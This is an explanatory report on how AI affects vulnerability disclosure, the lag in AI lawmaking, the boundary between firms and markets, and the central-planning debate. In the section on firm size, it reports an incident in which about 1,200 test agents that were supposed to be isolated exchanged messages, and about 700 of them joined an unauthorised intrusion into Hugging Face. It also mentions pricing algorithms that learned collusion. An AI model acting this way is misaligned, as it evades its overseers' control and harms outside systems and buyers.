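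Leaks also happened before AI. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky coordinated a secret repair of the system that translates web names into addresses. A security company accidentally revealed the flaw 13 days after the fixes came out. Moussouris notes that each additional finder of a flaw makes a leak more likely. AI increases the number of finders and shortens the time between a leak and an attack.

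Some maintainers would give up much of the secrecy. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that attackers can ask their own AI models to find flaws, and that the scarce resource is now the time to decide which reports are real. In October curl, which had already ended its bounty because of worthless AI-written reports, asked people to post low- and medium-severity flaws in public. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, recommends that other open-source projects do something similar. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, a post for the software company Red Hat, replies that the speed of AI does not remove the need for a process based on people and trust. The PHP case supports Fox for the gravest flaws, because ten weeks of secrecy allowed most of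 the repair to happen before attackers knew where to look. For minor flaws, secrecy brings less benefit and still takes up maintainers' scarce time.

### Lawmaking for frontier AI

Google and Anthropic could change their deadlines by announcing new ones, but a legislature has to agree on a text and then give companies and regulators time to prepare. Suppose each leading developer releases a new model every three months, and a law's main duties begin 18 months after it passes. Each developer will have released six more models by the time the duties apply. If drafting and debate took a year before that, the evidence behind the law will predate each developer's last ten models.

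The European Union's AI Act is an example of a long delay. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, when the best-known language model was GPT-3, and the proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added some after ChatGPT appeared, and these began to apply in August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5. The slow process did harm by leaving such models without specific rules for years, but it also gave legislators time to notice what the first draft had missed.

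Laws can move faster. California's governor signed a law on frontier AI (the most capable models) in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. OpenAI still released two new versions of its main model in those three months.

How much the delay matters depends on what the law refers to. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If better methods let developers train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing, that model could fall below the threshold. The law's duty to report serious safety incidents within 15 days will not go out of date in the same way, because it does not depend on how developers built the model. Legislators can also plan for change, as Project Zero did with its dated steps. California requires officials to review the law's definitions every year from 2027, though changing them still takes a new law.

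### Can general rules keep up?

Some lawyers doubt that new technology needs many new rules. The American judge Frank Easterbrook argued in 1996 that general law on matters such as property and contract would serve the internet better than a special law of cyberspace. Negligence law, for example, requires people to take reasonable care, and what counts as reasonable changes with the available tools. In 1928 two American tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm after their crews, who had no working radios, missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time and no statute required them to, but in 1932 an appeals court held the owners of the two tugs liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

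Contracts can adapt in a similar way. If an agreement calls for delivery within a "reasonable time", a court can expect faster delivery once faster transport is common, but a 90-day deadline does not change.

This reply is strongest when a court can identify who caused the harm and money can repair it. The tug owners could pay for the lost coal, and other owners could learn from the ruling. The reply is weaker when the damage is irreversible or more than the responsible company could ever pay for. Negligence law also worked badly for factory accidents, Ogburn's main example of cultural lag, because injured workers often could not win under its rules on fault. A contract binds only those who agree to it, so a promise among researchers to keep a flaw secret does not stop an attacker from finding it.

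General standards also take time to apply, because someone has to decide what was reasonable in each case. Project Zero used to negotiate with software makers over whether a flaw was fixed and whether they should get more time. It now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and Silvanovich writes that these negotiations are becoming unmanageable. The team has therefore replaced most of them with a set number of days. A computer can apply that limit, but people will have to revise it whenever the pace changes again.

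## Transaction costs and the boundary between firms and markets

Like Project Zero, companies look for ways to avoid repeated bargaining, such as hiring employees. A publisher that needs book covers can commission each one from a freelance designer, which means finding someone suitable, agreeing on a fee and checking the result. Or it can employ a designer and assign them the covers.

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms exist when prices can coordinate production. A worker who moves from one department to another usually does so because a manager orders it, not because the other department pays more. Coase argued that firms exist because trading at market prices brings transaction costs. An employment contract avoids many of them by replacing a series of bargains with one, in which the worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. It is most useful when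 the employer cannot say in advance what work will be needed.

The same reasoning explains why one firm does not produce everything. As a firm takes on more activities, each extra one costs more to manage, and managers make more mistakes. The firm stops growing when organising one more activity would cost as much as buying it on the market or having another firm organise it.

Let M be the cost of arranging a piece of work through the market and O the cost of organising it inside the firm. If the work itself costs the same either way, the firm keeps it inside when

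O < M.

Suppose it costs a publisher $100 to arrange each book cover, whether it uses a freelancer or an employee. If a computer program cuts that cost to $40 with a freelancer and $60 with an employee, the publisher turns to freelancers. If another program cuts it to $80 with a freelancer and $50 with an employee, the publisher hires a designer. Both programs lower both costs, and the boundary of the firm depends on which cost falls more.

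A new technology's effect on firm size is easy to misjudge. Coase wrote that the telephone and telegraph would tend to make firms larger because they made it cheaper to manage people at a distance. In a footnote, he added that firms would shrink if the telephone cut the cost of using markets by more than it cut the cost of managing. Laws can also move the boundary between firms and markets. A sales tax applies to goods sold between firms but not to goods transferred within one, so it encourages larger firms without any change in technology.

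### Railways and the telegraph

The business historian Alfred Chandler described the rise of large managed firms in *The Visible Hand* (1977). Before the 1840s, most American businesses were small enough for their owners to run in person. Railways were harder to run this way because trains travelling in opposite directions often shared a single track. After a fatal collision in 1841, the Western Railroad in Massachusetts divided its line into sections under salaried managers and set out who reported to whom. The telegraph later let managers follow trains along the line. By 1891 the Pennsylvania Railroad had about 110,000 employees, more than twice as many as the US armed forces.

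Some manufacturers then built large organisations of their own. The meat packer Gustavus Swift wanted to slaughter cattle in Chicago and sell chilled beef in eastern cities. The railways had invested in wagons for live cattle and showed little interest in refrigerated ones, so Swift acquired his own, along with cold stores and sales offices. The telegraph helped his staff match shipments with orders.

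The telegraph helped a firm grow in the beef trade, but in wheat it helped a market grow. Once Chicago's exchange had defined standard grades, a buyer could order a thousand bushels by telegraph from a stranger. A few words were enough to describe graded wheat, and it kept for months, while beef spoiled if anyone along the route was late.

The railways themselves are a weaker test of Coase's theory, because they would probably have been large even if contracts had cost nothing to write and enforce. Laying track was expensive, and a company with more traffic could spread that cost over more trips.

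### The prediction that computers would favour markets

Malone, Yates and Benjamin (1986), in *Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies*, predicted that computers would shift work from firms to markets. They reasoned that an outside supplier usually produces more cheaply because it serves many customers, but that buying takes more coordination than making, because the buyer has to compare suppliers and guard against being cheated. Computers make coordination cheaper for both firms and markets, but markets benefit more because they need more of it.

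Suppose a supplier can make a machine part for $800, while the company that needs it would have to spend $900. Buying the part takes five hours of coordination, and making it in-house takes two. If an hour of coordination costs $50, buying costs $1,050 in total and making costs $1,000, so the company makes the part. If computers cut the cost of an hour of coordination to $20, buying costs $900 and making costs $940. Buying is cheaper whenever an hour of coordination costs less than about $33.

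The full article, *Electronic markets and electronic hierarchies* (1987), predicted an overall shift towards markets, except for products that are complicated to describe or made for one customer. It gave the example of airlines, where the share of bookings made by travel agents rather than the airlines' own sales departments rose from 35 to 70 per cent after computerised reservation systems arrived. However, two of the largest airlines, United and American, owned the main systems. United's showed only its own flights, and American's listed American's flights first, until competitors and regulators put a stop to it.

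Erik Brynjolfsson, Thomas Malone and two colleagues tested the prediction in *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* (1994) by comparing American industries. They found that the average size of firms fell after investment in information technology (IT), and that the fall was largest two to three years later.

Later evidence suggests the opposite. In *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues (2023) used Census Bureau data to follow about 5,000 American firms. Firms that invested more in IT increased their sales, and the largest firms benefited most. The effect on employment was smaller and less clear. An earlier version by Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang was more definite, reporting that an extra $60 of IT spending per worker was associated with about two more employees and $1 million more revenue per firm. For a firm with 1,000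 workers, that would be $1 million in sales from $60,000 of spending, so the figure probably also reflects other differences between firms. To better estimate the effect of IT itself, they also predicted IT spending from the share of sedentary jobs in each industry, since people who sit at desks tend to use computers. That method also linked IT to growth, most clearly in revenue.

They attribute the growth to software, which lets a company copy a good procedure everywhere at little extra cost, as the pharmacy chain CVS did in 4,000 shops. In *Information Technology and Returns to Scale*, Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard (2019) find that larger French firms use IT more intensively than smaller ones in the same industry, and argue that IT eases the organisational limits on growth.

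Differences between industries may explain part of the conflict with the 1994 result. In a 2025 presentation, Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues showed that the average firm had shrunk in manufacturing but grown in wholesale, retail and services. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2022) found that the largest 1 per cent of American corporations had increased their share of assets and sales over a century that included the telephone, the computer and the internet. The increase was greatest in industries that invested heavily in research and IT.

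None of these studies measures the boundary of the firm directly. When CVS opens another shop, it employs more people but still buys the same things from outsiders. A manufacturer can cut half its staff by contracting out their work or by installing robots, and only contracting out is a shift towards markets. The study of shippers and trucking companies earlier in this report came closer to measuring the boundary, because it recorded who did the same job before and after the computers arrived.

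### AI agents as buyers and sellers

In 1986 Malone and his co-authors imagined "automated buyers' agents" that would choose flights to suit each traveller. AI agents can now search, bargain and pay on someone's behalf. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that such agents could find prices, negotiate, write contracts and check compliance at very low cost. If they do this well, M falls sharply and companies should reconsider what to make themselves and what to buy.

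Shahidi and colleagues argue that people will use an AI agent if it makes better decisions than they would, or about equally good ones with much less effort. They expect early use in markets where people already pay human agents, such as property and recruitment. Whether an agent is worth using depends largely on how complicated the customer's wishes are. Someone selling a house mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, which is easy to explain. A buyer cares about the commute, the schools, the light and dozens of other things, and may not be able to list them all.

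An AI agent's mistakes about what a person wants can cancel the benefit of a wider search. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by Annie Liang in which AI "clones" look for partners on people's behalf. The clones can search an unlimited population, but each is a slightly inaccurate copy of the person it represents. When enough characteristics matter, people do better by meeting just two candidates themselves than by relying on the clones.

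Whose interests an agent serves also depends on who supplies it. Customers might bring their own agent to every shop or use one the shop provides, which Shahidi and colleagues compare to renting shoes at a bowling alley. The shop's agent has better information about the stock but may steer customers towards whatever earns the shop most. Companies can copy software almost for free, so agents should be much cheaper than human brokers. But if agents bargain better with more computing power, customers could end up paying more for them when more money is at stake.

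Cheap agents would also make some unusual markets practical. In a method called deferred acceptance, job-seekers first apply to their favourite employer. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. Employers can drop someone they had kept if a better applicant arrives. When the rejections stop, no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their current matches. The method needs long rankings from everyone. Few people would rank a thousand employers themselves, but an agent could draw up the list from a conversation with them.

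Shahidi and colleagues give two main reasons why markets might not improve as much as this suggests. One is congestion, which already affects job applications. If an agent asks 200 plumbers for a quote instead of three, and each spends ten minutes on it, the plumbers together spend more than 33 hours. One remedy is to charge for requests, and the internet company Cloudflare has introduced a way for websites to charge AI programs that visit them.

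The other reason is that sellers can make prices hard to compare, by splitting them into fees or varying a product so that no two offers are quite alike. Large price differences for the same product remained after the internet made comparison easier, although many economists had expected prices to converge. Sellers may obscure prices more once buyers have better tools. They could also use what an agent reveals about its owner to charge that person more, so an agent may have to keep some of the owner's preferences secret.

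In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a published comment on the chapter, Rothschild expects the largest changes in purchases too small to be worth a person's time. Someone whose time is worth $30 an hour loses about eight cents by spending ten seconds on a payment, so nobody approves purchases of a tenth of a cent one by one. Agents could make millions of such purchases, for example to buy single facts from a database.

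Rothschild's main worry is that large platforms will stop outside agents from communicating freely with the businesses on them. Transaction costs would then stay high, even if the technology could lower them, because the platforms profit from them. He also argues that agents should be compared with customers choosing for themselves, who may look at only three products and pick the one at the top of the page, rather than with a perfect adviser.

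### Experiments with trading agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which AI agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. The customers' agents had to search for things such as a particular meal or a home repair, ask questions, compare offers and pay. When the search tool found the right businesses for them, the best models came close to the optimal result for customers. With more realistic search and more options, they did much worse. The agents also tended to accept the first reasonable offer, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better product. Businesses in such a market would have a reason to compete on speed, as trading firms do on stock exchanges.

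*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) tested AI agents bargaining over consumer products. The buyer's agent had a budget, and the seller's agent knew what the product had cost the seller. Hadfield and Koh note "large disparities" in the deals that different models obtained. Some agents agreed to pay more than their owner's budget or to sell at a loss. A simple check outside the model could prevent these mistakes.

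In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bargained on behalf of 69 employees, each with $100 to spend, over real goods their colleagues wanted to sell. The agents completed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. People whose agent ran on a stronger model got better terms, and those with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. The participants all worked for the same company and the sums were small, so nobody had much reason to cheat. In a market of strangers, a disadvantage that customers cannot see would be harder to correct, because they would not know to change agents.

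Agents can also serve their owners at other people's expense. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which separate pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to cooperate. If agents did this in real markets, buyers would spend less to find a supplier but pay more for the product.

The models in the two 2025 experiments are now out of date, and newer ones probably make fewer errors of arithmetic and judgement. But better models will not by themselves remove the incentive to reply first or the advantage of paying for a stronger agent, because both come from the way the market works.

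### How AI could make firms larger

AI could also reduce O, the cost of organising work inside a firm, which Coase compares with the cost of trading in a market. People can pass on only part of what they know, and many would rather work less. Hadfield and Koh suggest that these human limits stop firms from growing, and that AI agents may not share them. Copies of one model can exchange complete files and pursue the same goal, an advantage for large organisations that the computer engineer Wei Dai pointed out in 2019.

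Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, turn this idea into a model. They distinguish competence, meaning skill at tasks such as coding or writing, from coordination, the ability to work well with others. In their main example, output per member of a firm with m members is

L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(y−1).

L is the firm's competence. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. They set φ, the strength of that gain, at 1.75. In the last term, y is the members' average coordination ability. When y is below 1, each extra member makes working together harder. Output per member is then highest at a size of

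m* = φ/(1 − y) − 1.

| Average coordination ability (y) | Best size of firm |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

In the formula, the best firm size does not depend on competence. Doubling everyone's skill doubles output at every size, so a firm of six is still the most productive. But a small gain in coordination can transform an industry if y is already close to 1.

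The example also shows why a team can outperform an individual who is more capable than any of its members. In the model, a low score in either skill sharply reduces overall competence, so a coder who scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing has an overall competence of only 1.8. A writer with the opposite scores has the same competence. A firm with equal numbers of both averages 5 on each skill and has a competence of 5. An AI can therefore be more competent than either person alone but less competent than the two working together.

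AI may make firms shrink before they grow. Suppose a firm's human members have a coordination ability of 0.78, which gives a best size of about seven. Replacing half of them with AI that is better at the tasks but has a coordination ability of only 0.60 lowers the average to 0.69 and the best size to between four and five. If AI coordination later passes 1, a single firm of AI agents can undercut all others in a large market, though small human firms can survive in niches too small for the AI firm to use its advantage. As coordination improves further, the AI firm needs fewer agents, because each produces more and demand is limited.

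Today's systems seem to be well below that threshold. Imas and colleagues cite estimates implying that ten times as many agents produce only about three to five times as much. The estimates leave out the value of finishing sooner, which is often the reason for using many agents. In other tests, teams of agents failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, often because they lost information when handing over work.

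An incident in July 2026 complicates this picture. According to Imas and colleagues, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other in a cybersecurity test found a way to exchange some 70,000 messages. About 700 of the agents then took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. They evidently could coordinate on a large scale, but not on the task they had been given. A firm needs coordination that its managers control, and agents may become capable of that later than they become able to coordinate at all.

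Imas and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, stress that their scenarios are not forecasts, and they expect regulation, limited capacity and competition between AI providers to prevent a single giant firm. A more important limitation for Coase's question is that the firms in the model sell in a market where trading costs nothing, so the model shows what happens when O falls but not when M falls as well. *The Coasean Singularity?* deals mainly with M, and neither work estimates which of the two will fall more.

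### Is the firm becoming obsolete?

Imas and colleagues cite early research in which start-ups built around AI had 25 per cent fewer employees than others founded at the same time, with smaller shares of managers and junior staff. That fits the first stage of their model, but founders who choose to rely on AI may have wanted small companies anyway. A firm with fewer employees also does not necessarily buy more from outsiders, since AI may do the work inside the firm that employees would otherwise have done.

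The strongest argument that firms will lose their purpose starts from Coase's point that employers hire people partly because nobody can write a contract for work that is still unknown. If AI agents could agree on a new contract within seconds whenever something changed, a publisher would have less need for a permanent designer. Work that is easy to describe and check is therefore likely to move out of firms.

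Firms also solve problems that quick bargaining does not. A driver who owns a truck can refuse a return load no matter how easily the two sides can negotiate, so a company that depends on the truck may prefer to own it. Trading partners also need someone they can sue. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents have no system of legal identity or registration, and that courts seldom hold people liable for actions they could not foresee. Until the law settles who is liable for an agent's actions, a company with assets and a reputation will be a safer partner than an agent whose owner is unknown.

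More trading can make some firms larger. Airline reservation systems moved sales out of the airlines' own offices, and the companies that owned them charged other airlines to use them. If AI agents do most of the world's shopping, the firms that run the marketplaces they use could become very large in the same way.

The evidence so far suggests that firms are changing in size and make-up but not disappearing. Payrolls will be an increasingly poor guide to that change. Coase defined a firm by who directs the work. If the buyer settles the details after signing the contract, the relationship counts as a firm. A company that rents AI agents and gives them new instructions every hour is legally buying a service, but by Coase's definition it is organising the work itself. Such a company could dismiss most of its staff and still direct more of the economy than before.

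## Central planning and the industrial technology it suited

A centrally planned economy is an extreme case of Coase's question about why firms exist, because one organisation directs almost all production, as if the whole country were a single company. The state owns the factories, and a planning office decides what each one makes and which materials it receives. The Soviet Union worked this way from the late 1920s, and most of Eastern Europe from about 1950 until 1989.

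Better computers might help planners find a good plan, but technology might also make this impossible by making products more varied and quicker to change. Economists began arguing about how hard planning is long before anyone could try it on a computer.

### The socialist calculation debate

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not compare costs. If the state owned every mine, machine and steelworks, nobody would trade them, so they would have no market prices. He accepted that the state could still let people buy consumer goods with money.

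Suppose a factory can make a batch of spades with ten tons of steel and 200 hours of labour, or with six tons and 400 hours. If a ton of steel is worth 30 hours of labour, the first method uses the equivalent of 500 hours and the second 580, so the first is better. If a ton is worth 80 hours, the totals are 1,000 and 880, so the second is better. Engineers who can describe both methods exactly still can't choose between them without knowing how valuable steel is everywhere else, and Mises thought they could learn this only from trade between owners.

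Other economists had already shown that a socialist state could in theory find these values by solving a very large set of equations. In 1935 Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian economist, replied that nobody could solve them in practice. The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in 1936 and 1937 that a planning board could find the values by trial and error instead. It could announce a price for steel and tell managers to use whichever method was cheapest at that price. At 40 hours a ton, the spade factories would all choose the method that uses more steel, and steel would run short. If the board raised the price to 60, they would all choose the method that uses less, and steel would pile up. The board would keep adjusting the price until it reached about 50, where the two methods cost the same. These prices would reflect scarcity, as Mises required, but without private owners.

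Hayek's later "knowledge problem" argument, best known from a 1945 essay, is harder to answer. He argued that the facts needed to run an economy are scattered among millions of people, and no planner can have them all. A foreman knows that one lathe is unreliable, and a shipping agent knows which boat will leave half empty. These facts change daily. Some are tacit, meaning people can act on them but cannot fully put them into words. Market prices let people benefit from each other's knowledge without collecting it in one place. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise, though most never learn why.

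Lange's board could imitate this for ordinary steel, but less easily for a machine built for one factory, because there is no stock of such machines to watch. Managers may also have reason to mislead the board, since a factory that reports spare capacity can expect a higher target next year. But removing that incentive would not solve Hayek's problem, because even an honest manager could not write down everything the staff know.

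### Lange's computer and Shalizi's estimate

In a 1967 essay, Lange wrote that his reply to Hayek would now be much simpler: "so what's the trouble?" He argued that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second, and the market looked to him like a computing device from before electronics. He added that markets adjust slowly, can overshoot, and take income from some people whenever prices change. But he conceded that some economic problems might be too large for any computer.

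This reply is about solving equations, not about collecting the facts that go into them. Even on speed, Lange was too optimistic, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi explained in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). Shalizi considered linear programming, a method pioneered by the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich. It finds the most valuable combination of products that the available resources and known production methods allow. For n variables and m constraints, the best algorithms Shalizi knew of needed a number of steps proportional to

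(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε),

where ε is the error that planners will accept. For large problems, the time therefore grows roughly as n^3.5.

The Soviet economy made about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Software in 2012 could solve a problem with that many variables in a few minutes, though Shalizi generously assumed one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to a shopper in Moscow, so a plan has to count the same coat in different places as different products. A plan covering a thousand places would have 12 billion variables.

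| Variables | Time if it grows as n^3.5 | Time if it grows as n² |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 1 second | 1 second |
| 120 million | 53 minutes | 100 seconds |
| 1.2 billion | 116 days | 2.8 hours |
| 12 billion | 1,000 years | 12 days |

The right-hand column is only for comparison and shows how much the estimate depends on the exponent. Shalizi's formula is an upper limit that covers even the hardest problems. Real plans might have some structure that makes them easier to solve, though he saw no good reason to expect it. Algorithms and computers also improve. The mathematician Martin Grötschel noted that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. The thousand-year estimate therefore applies only to the technology of 2012. In a follow-up, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi agrees that the difficulties are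 "about scale, not principle".

Some apparent shortcuts for calculating a plan don't help much. Accepting an error of 1 per cent instead of 0.01 per cent only halves the computing time. Calculating just the right prices and leaving the rest to managers is as hard as calculating the whole plan. Planning each part of the economy separately, without regard to the others, is much faster, but each part then behaves rather like a firm, and something like a market has to coordinate them.

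The computer scientist Paul Cockshott proposed a quicker method in *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* (1990). It calculates the inputs needed to make a given list of products, but doesn't address how planners choose the list. In the spade example, it would calculate how much steel was needed once someone had decided how many spades to make and how to make them. Shalizi objects that those decisions are the hard part.

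Even with unlimited computing power, planners would have to decide how many towels to give up for one more nappy, and people disagree about such trade-offs. A company can decide by looking at its profits, but a planning office that sets the prices itself cannot. Fixed costs also make planning harder, because no general method quickly solves large problems that include them. For example, a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs much the same whether the plane is full or nearly empty.

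Planners in Eastern Europe never attempted a calculation on this scale. They used models of what each industry needed from the others to help set targets that existing capacity could meet, as Dennison and Klein describe in *The Socialist Experiment and Beyond*. How well such a rough plan works depends partly on what the factories make.

### Mass production and flexible production

Mass production means making long runs of identical goods, usually on machines designed for one purpose. If a tractor factory makes a single model for five years, its planners need only one list of parts. If it makes 40 versions and revises each twice a year, they need 400 lists over the same period, and all its suppliers' plans have to change too. By Shalizi's formula, doubling the number of products multiplies the calculation required by about eleven. The knowledge problem also gets worse, because planners must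 find out what the buyers of each version want.

From the 1970s, computer-controlled machine tools made it much cheaper to produce a variety of goods. Workers could switch to another part by loading a new program instead of rebuilding the production line. Factories using this "flexible production" could respond quickly to customers, but only if managers were free to change products and suppliers. Yearly plans gave managers little freedom or incentive to do so.

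*Fordism and Socialist Development* (1990) names large-scale production as a foundation of the Soviet model, along with nationalisation and central planning. In the Second World War, the Soviet Union made more weapons than Germany, although most of the obvious differences between the two economies favoured Germany. Harrison, in *Industrial mobilisation for World War II*, concludes by elimination that mass production was the reason. But war also gave Soviet planners an unusually clear goal, so their success with tanks does not show that they could have done as well with shoes or furniture.

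*Catching up, forging ahead or falling behind?* (Tiits, Kattel et al., 2008) draws on the economist Carlota Pérez to argue that the Soviet system failed because it could not move from mass production to information technology. If so, planning had become what Marx called a fetter on production, as G. A. Cohen's reading of history would predict.

### Czechoslovak and British industry

Czechoslovakia is a good test of this claim because it was already industrialised before planning began. *When and why did Eastern European economies begin to fail?* (Broadberry and Klein, 2011) compares its industrial output per unit of labour with Britain's from 1921 to 1991. Between the wars, under private ownership, the Czechoslovak level was about two-thirds of the British one. Under planning, it rose to about three-quarters by the early 1960s, slipped back, and then fell much faster in the 1980s, to about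 one-third. Broadberry and Klein conclude that planning performed well enough in the era of mass production but could not adapt to flexible production.

Long comparisons of this kind usually start by comparing the two countries' output directly in a benchmark year, then use each country's growth figures to work out the ratio in other years. Broadberry and Burhop, in *Comparative Productivity in British and German Manufacturing Before World War II*, checked direct comparisons against ratios calculated from growth figures. If the benchmark ratio is 66 per cent, and productivity then grows by 4 per cent a year in Czechoslovakia and 3 per cent in Britain, the ratio after twelve years is 74 per cent. But if Czechoslovak statisticians overstated growth by one percentage point a year, the true ratio is still 66 per cent. The rise to three-quarters is small enough for such an error to matter.

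Even the benchmark is hard to measure, because planners set prices by decree and the quality of goods differed. Van Ark, Monnikhof and Timmer (1999), in *Prices, Quantities, and Productivity in Industry*, compared Czechoslovak and West German factories by matching similar products. To adjust for quality, they compared the price of a Škoda in West Germany with that of the average German car. Correcting for cars alone changed their price ratio for all manufacturing by 16 per cent. An error of that size would move a productivity ratio of 33 per cent by about five points, which is far too little to explain a fall from 75 per cent.

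The timing is the best argument that the change in industrial technology made the country fall behind. The country had central planning both while it was gaining on Britain and while it was falling behind, so a constant flaw in planning cannot explain the reversal, whereas the change in technology could. But a national productivity ratio doesn't show how individual factories worked, so it can't rule out other changes in the same years as the cause.

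The ratio of Czechoslovak to British productivity also depends on how well Britain performed. *How to bury the lede* (2017) summarises research by the economic historian Nick Crafts, who attributes Britain's disappointing early post-war productivity growth to weak management, bad industrial relations, poor policy and too little investment. Broadberry has argued elsewhere that British factories had little success with American mass-production methods before 1979. Czechoslovakia may therefore have gained ground partly because Britain was unusually bad at mass production. Faster British growth later would have lowered the ratio even if Czechoslovak productivity had not fallen. For example, if British productivity rises by 4 per cent a year for ten years and Czechoslovak productivity stays the same, a ratio of 50 per cent falls to 34 per cent.

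### Investment, labour and the war

Alexander Klein later co-wrote one of the main challenges to this explanation, *Why did socialist economies fail?* (Vonyó and Klein, 2019), which re-estimated investment in Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland between 1950 and 1989. Vonyó and Klein do not deny that planning was inefficient, but they argue that earlier researchers trusted official investment figures and so blamed too much of the slowdown on inefficiency.

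Their method divides economic growth into the contributions of capital, labour and efficiency:

growth of output = 0.4 × growth of capital + 0.6 × growth of labour + growth of efficiency.

Official figures that overstate investment can make an economy that is short of machines look as if it uses them badly. Suppose output grows by 2 per cent a year, and capital and labour have weights of 0.4 and 0.6 in the calculation. If official figures put capital growth at 5 per cent and labour growth at 1 per cent, efficiency appears to fall by 0.6 per cent a year. If capital really grew by only 2 per cent and labour did not grow at all, efficiency rose by 1.2 per cent a year.

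According to Vonyó and Klein, the official figures were wrong partly because suppliers inflated the prices of new machines by claiming major innovations they had not made, or quietly lowered the machines' quality. In the official figures, Polish investment even doubled between 1972 and 1975. In the new estimates, investment in machinery fell sharply in all three countries in the 1980s. Labour input fell in Hungary and Poland and hardly grew in Czechoslovakia, partly because of shorter working weeks. Efficiency kept growing, but more slowly than in the early post-war decades.

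The war may also help explain Czechoslovakia's early success. Its industry had gained equipment during the war, and the country then expelled its ethnic Germans, which left more machines than the remaining workers could use. Farm workers who moved into industry put this idle capacity to work. Vonyó and Klein think this contributed to the rapid efficiency gains of the 1950s. If they are right, those gains owe less to any special fit between planning and mass production.

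These findings do not rule out the technological explanation. Vonyó and Klein studied whole economies, while Broadberry and Klein studied industry, where a failure to adopt flexible methods would have done the most damage. Efficiency in Czechoslovakia had also grown only modestly since the 1960s. And the two explanations overlap, because flexible production requires new machines. A factory that could not buy computer-controlled tools would have fallen behind even if its managers had been free to use such tools as they liked.

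Vonyó (2016), in *War and socialism*, compared 24 European countries to test whether planned economies grew more slowly than others in similar circumstances. The planned economies underperformed even after he allowed for how poor they were at the start, how much they invested and how much education improved. The rest of the gap could come from planning or from something else these countries shared.

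### Oil, debt and policy

Cheap Soviet oil had encouraged factories in the smaller socialist countries to use a lot of energy. Until 1975, the Soviet Union fixed its oil price for five years at a time, normally well below the world price. It then adjusted the price every year based on a five-year average of world prices, so its allies' import bills kept rising into the 1980s. Governments that had borrowed from the West also had to pay much higher interest after 1980. To save foreign currency, they cut imports and investment in machinery.

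*The jockey, horse and racetrack revisited* (Grieveson, Holzner and Jovanović, 2024), a study for the Vienna Institute for International Economic Studies (wiiw), concludes that these shocks, policy mistakes and flaws in the system itself all contributed to the collapse around 1990. It argues that the socialist economies might have survived with less borrowing and better policies, and that the Soviet change in oil pricing was an especially serious mistake.

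Foreign debt explains less about Czechoslovakia than about Poland, because Czechoslovakia borrowed little in the 1970s. The wiiw study also addresses a different question, since an economy can lag behind its neighbours for decades without collapsing, and governments can fall for reasons unrelated to industry.

Some of the institute's earlier work supports the technological explanation. In 1981 it reported that the weaknesses of planning had been growing as the economies became more complex, while cheap oil and Western credit temporarily made up for them. Its economists wrote this before the sharpest part of Czechoslovakia's decline, so their explanation was not purely hindsight. But economies can become more complex in many ways besides adopting flexible production.

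### What the comparison can isolate

The Czechoslovak figures are good evidence that planning harmed industry more at some stages than at others, since the country kept pace with Britain until the 1960s. Dennison and Klein point out that Eastern Europe was already behind in the nineteenth century, but this cannot explain the later decline, because Czechoslovak industry fell to half of its own pre-war level relative to Britain.

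The comparison cannot separate the effect of flexible production from those of expensive oil, scarce machinery and Britain's recovery, because all four affected the ratio at about the same time. Researchers would need to compare industries, as Baker and Hubbard did with trucks. If planning failed because it could not handle flexible production, Czechoslovakia should have fallen furthest behind in industries such as machine tools, where methods changed greatly, and less in cement, where they changed little. This difference should appear even between industries with similar investment and energy use.

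According to *convergence and not* (2016), labour productivity in the median of eleven Eastern European countries rose only from 38 to 48 per cent of the American level between 1990 and 2015. This slow gain is weak evidence that planning was not the main obstacle, because abolishing planning also broke up the supply chains that planners had built. Tiits and colleagues describe Soviet industrial complexes so tightly linked that the failure of one part could bring down the rest. In the Czech Republic, the switch set industry back for years, and industrial value added did not return to its 1990 level until about 2004 or 2005.

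## Whether AI removes the knowledge argument for markets

Any planner would face Hayek's knowledge problem, whatever held back Czechoslovak industry. People cannot pass on much of what they know, and no single mind could take it all in. AI might weaken both parts of this argument. A system trained on recordings of skilled work can learn things the workers could never write down, and it can read far more reports than a planning office can.

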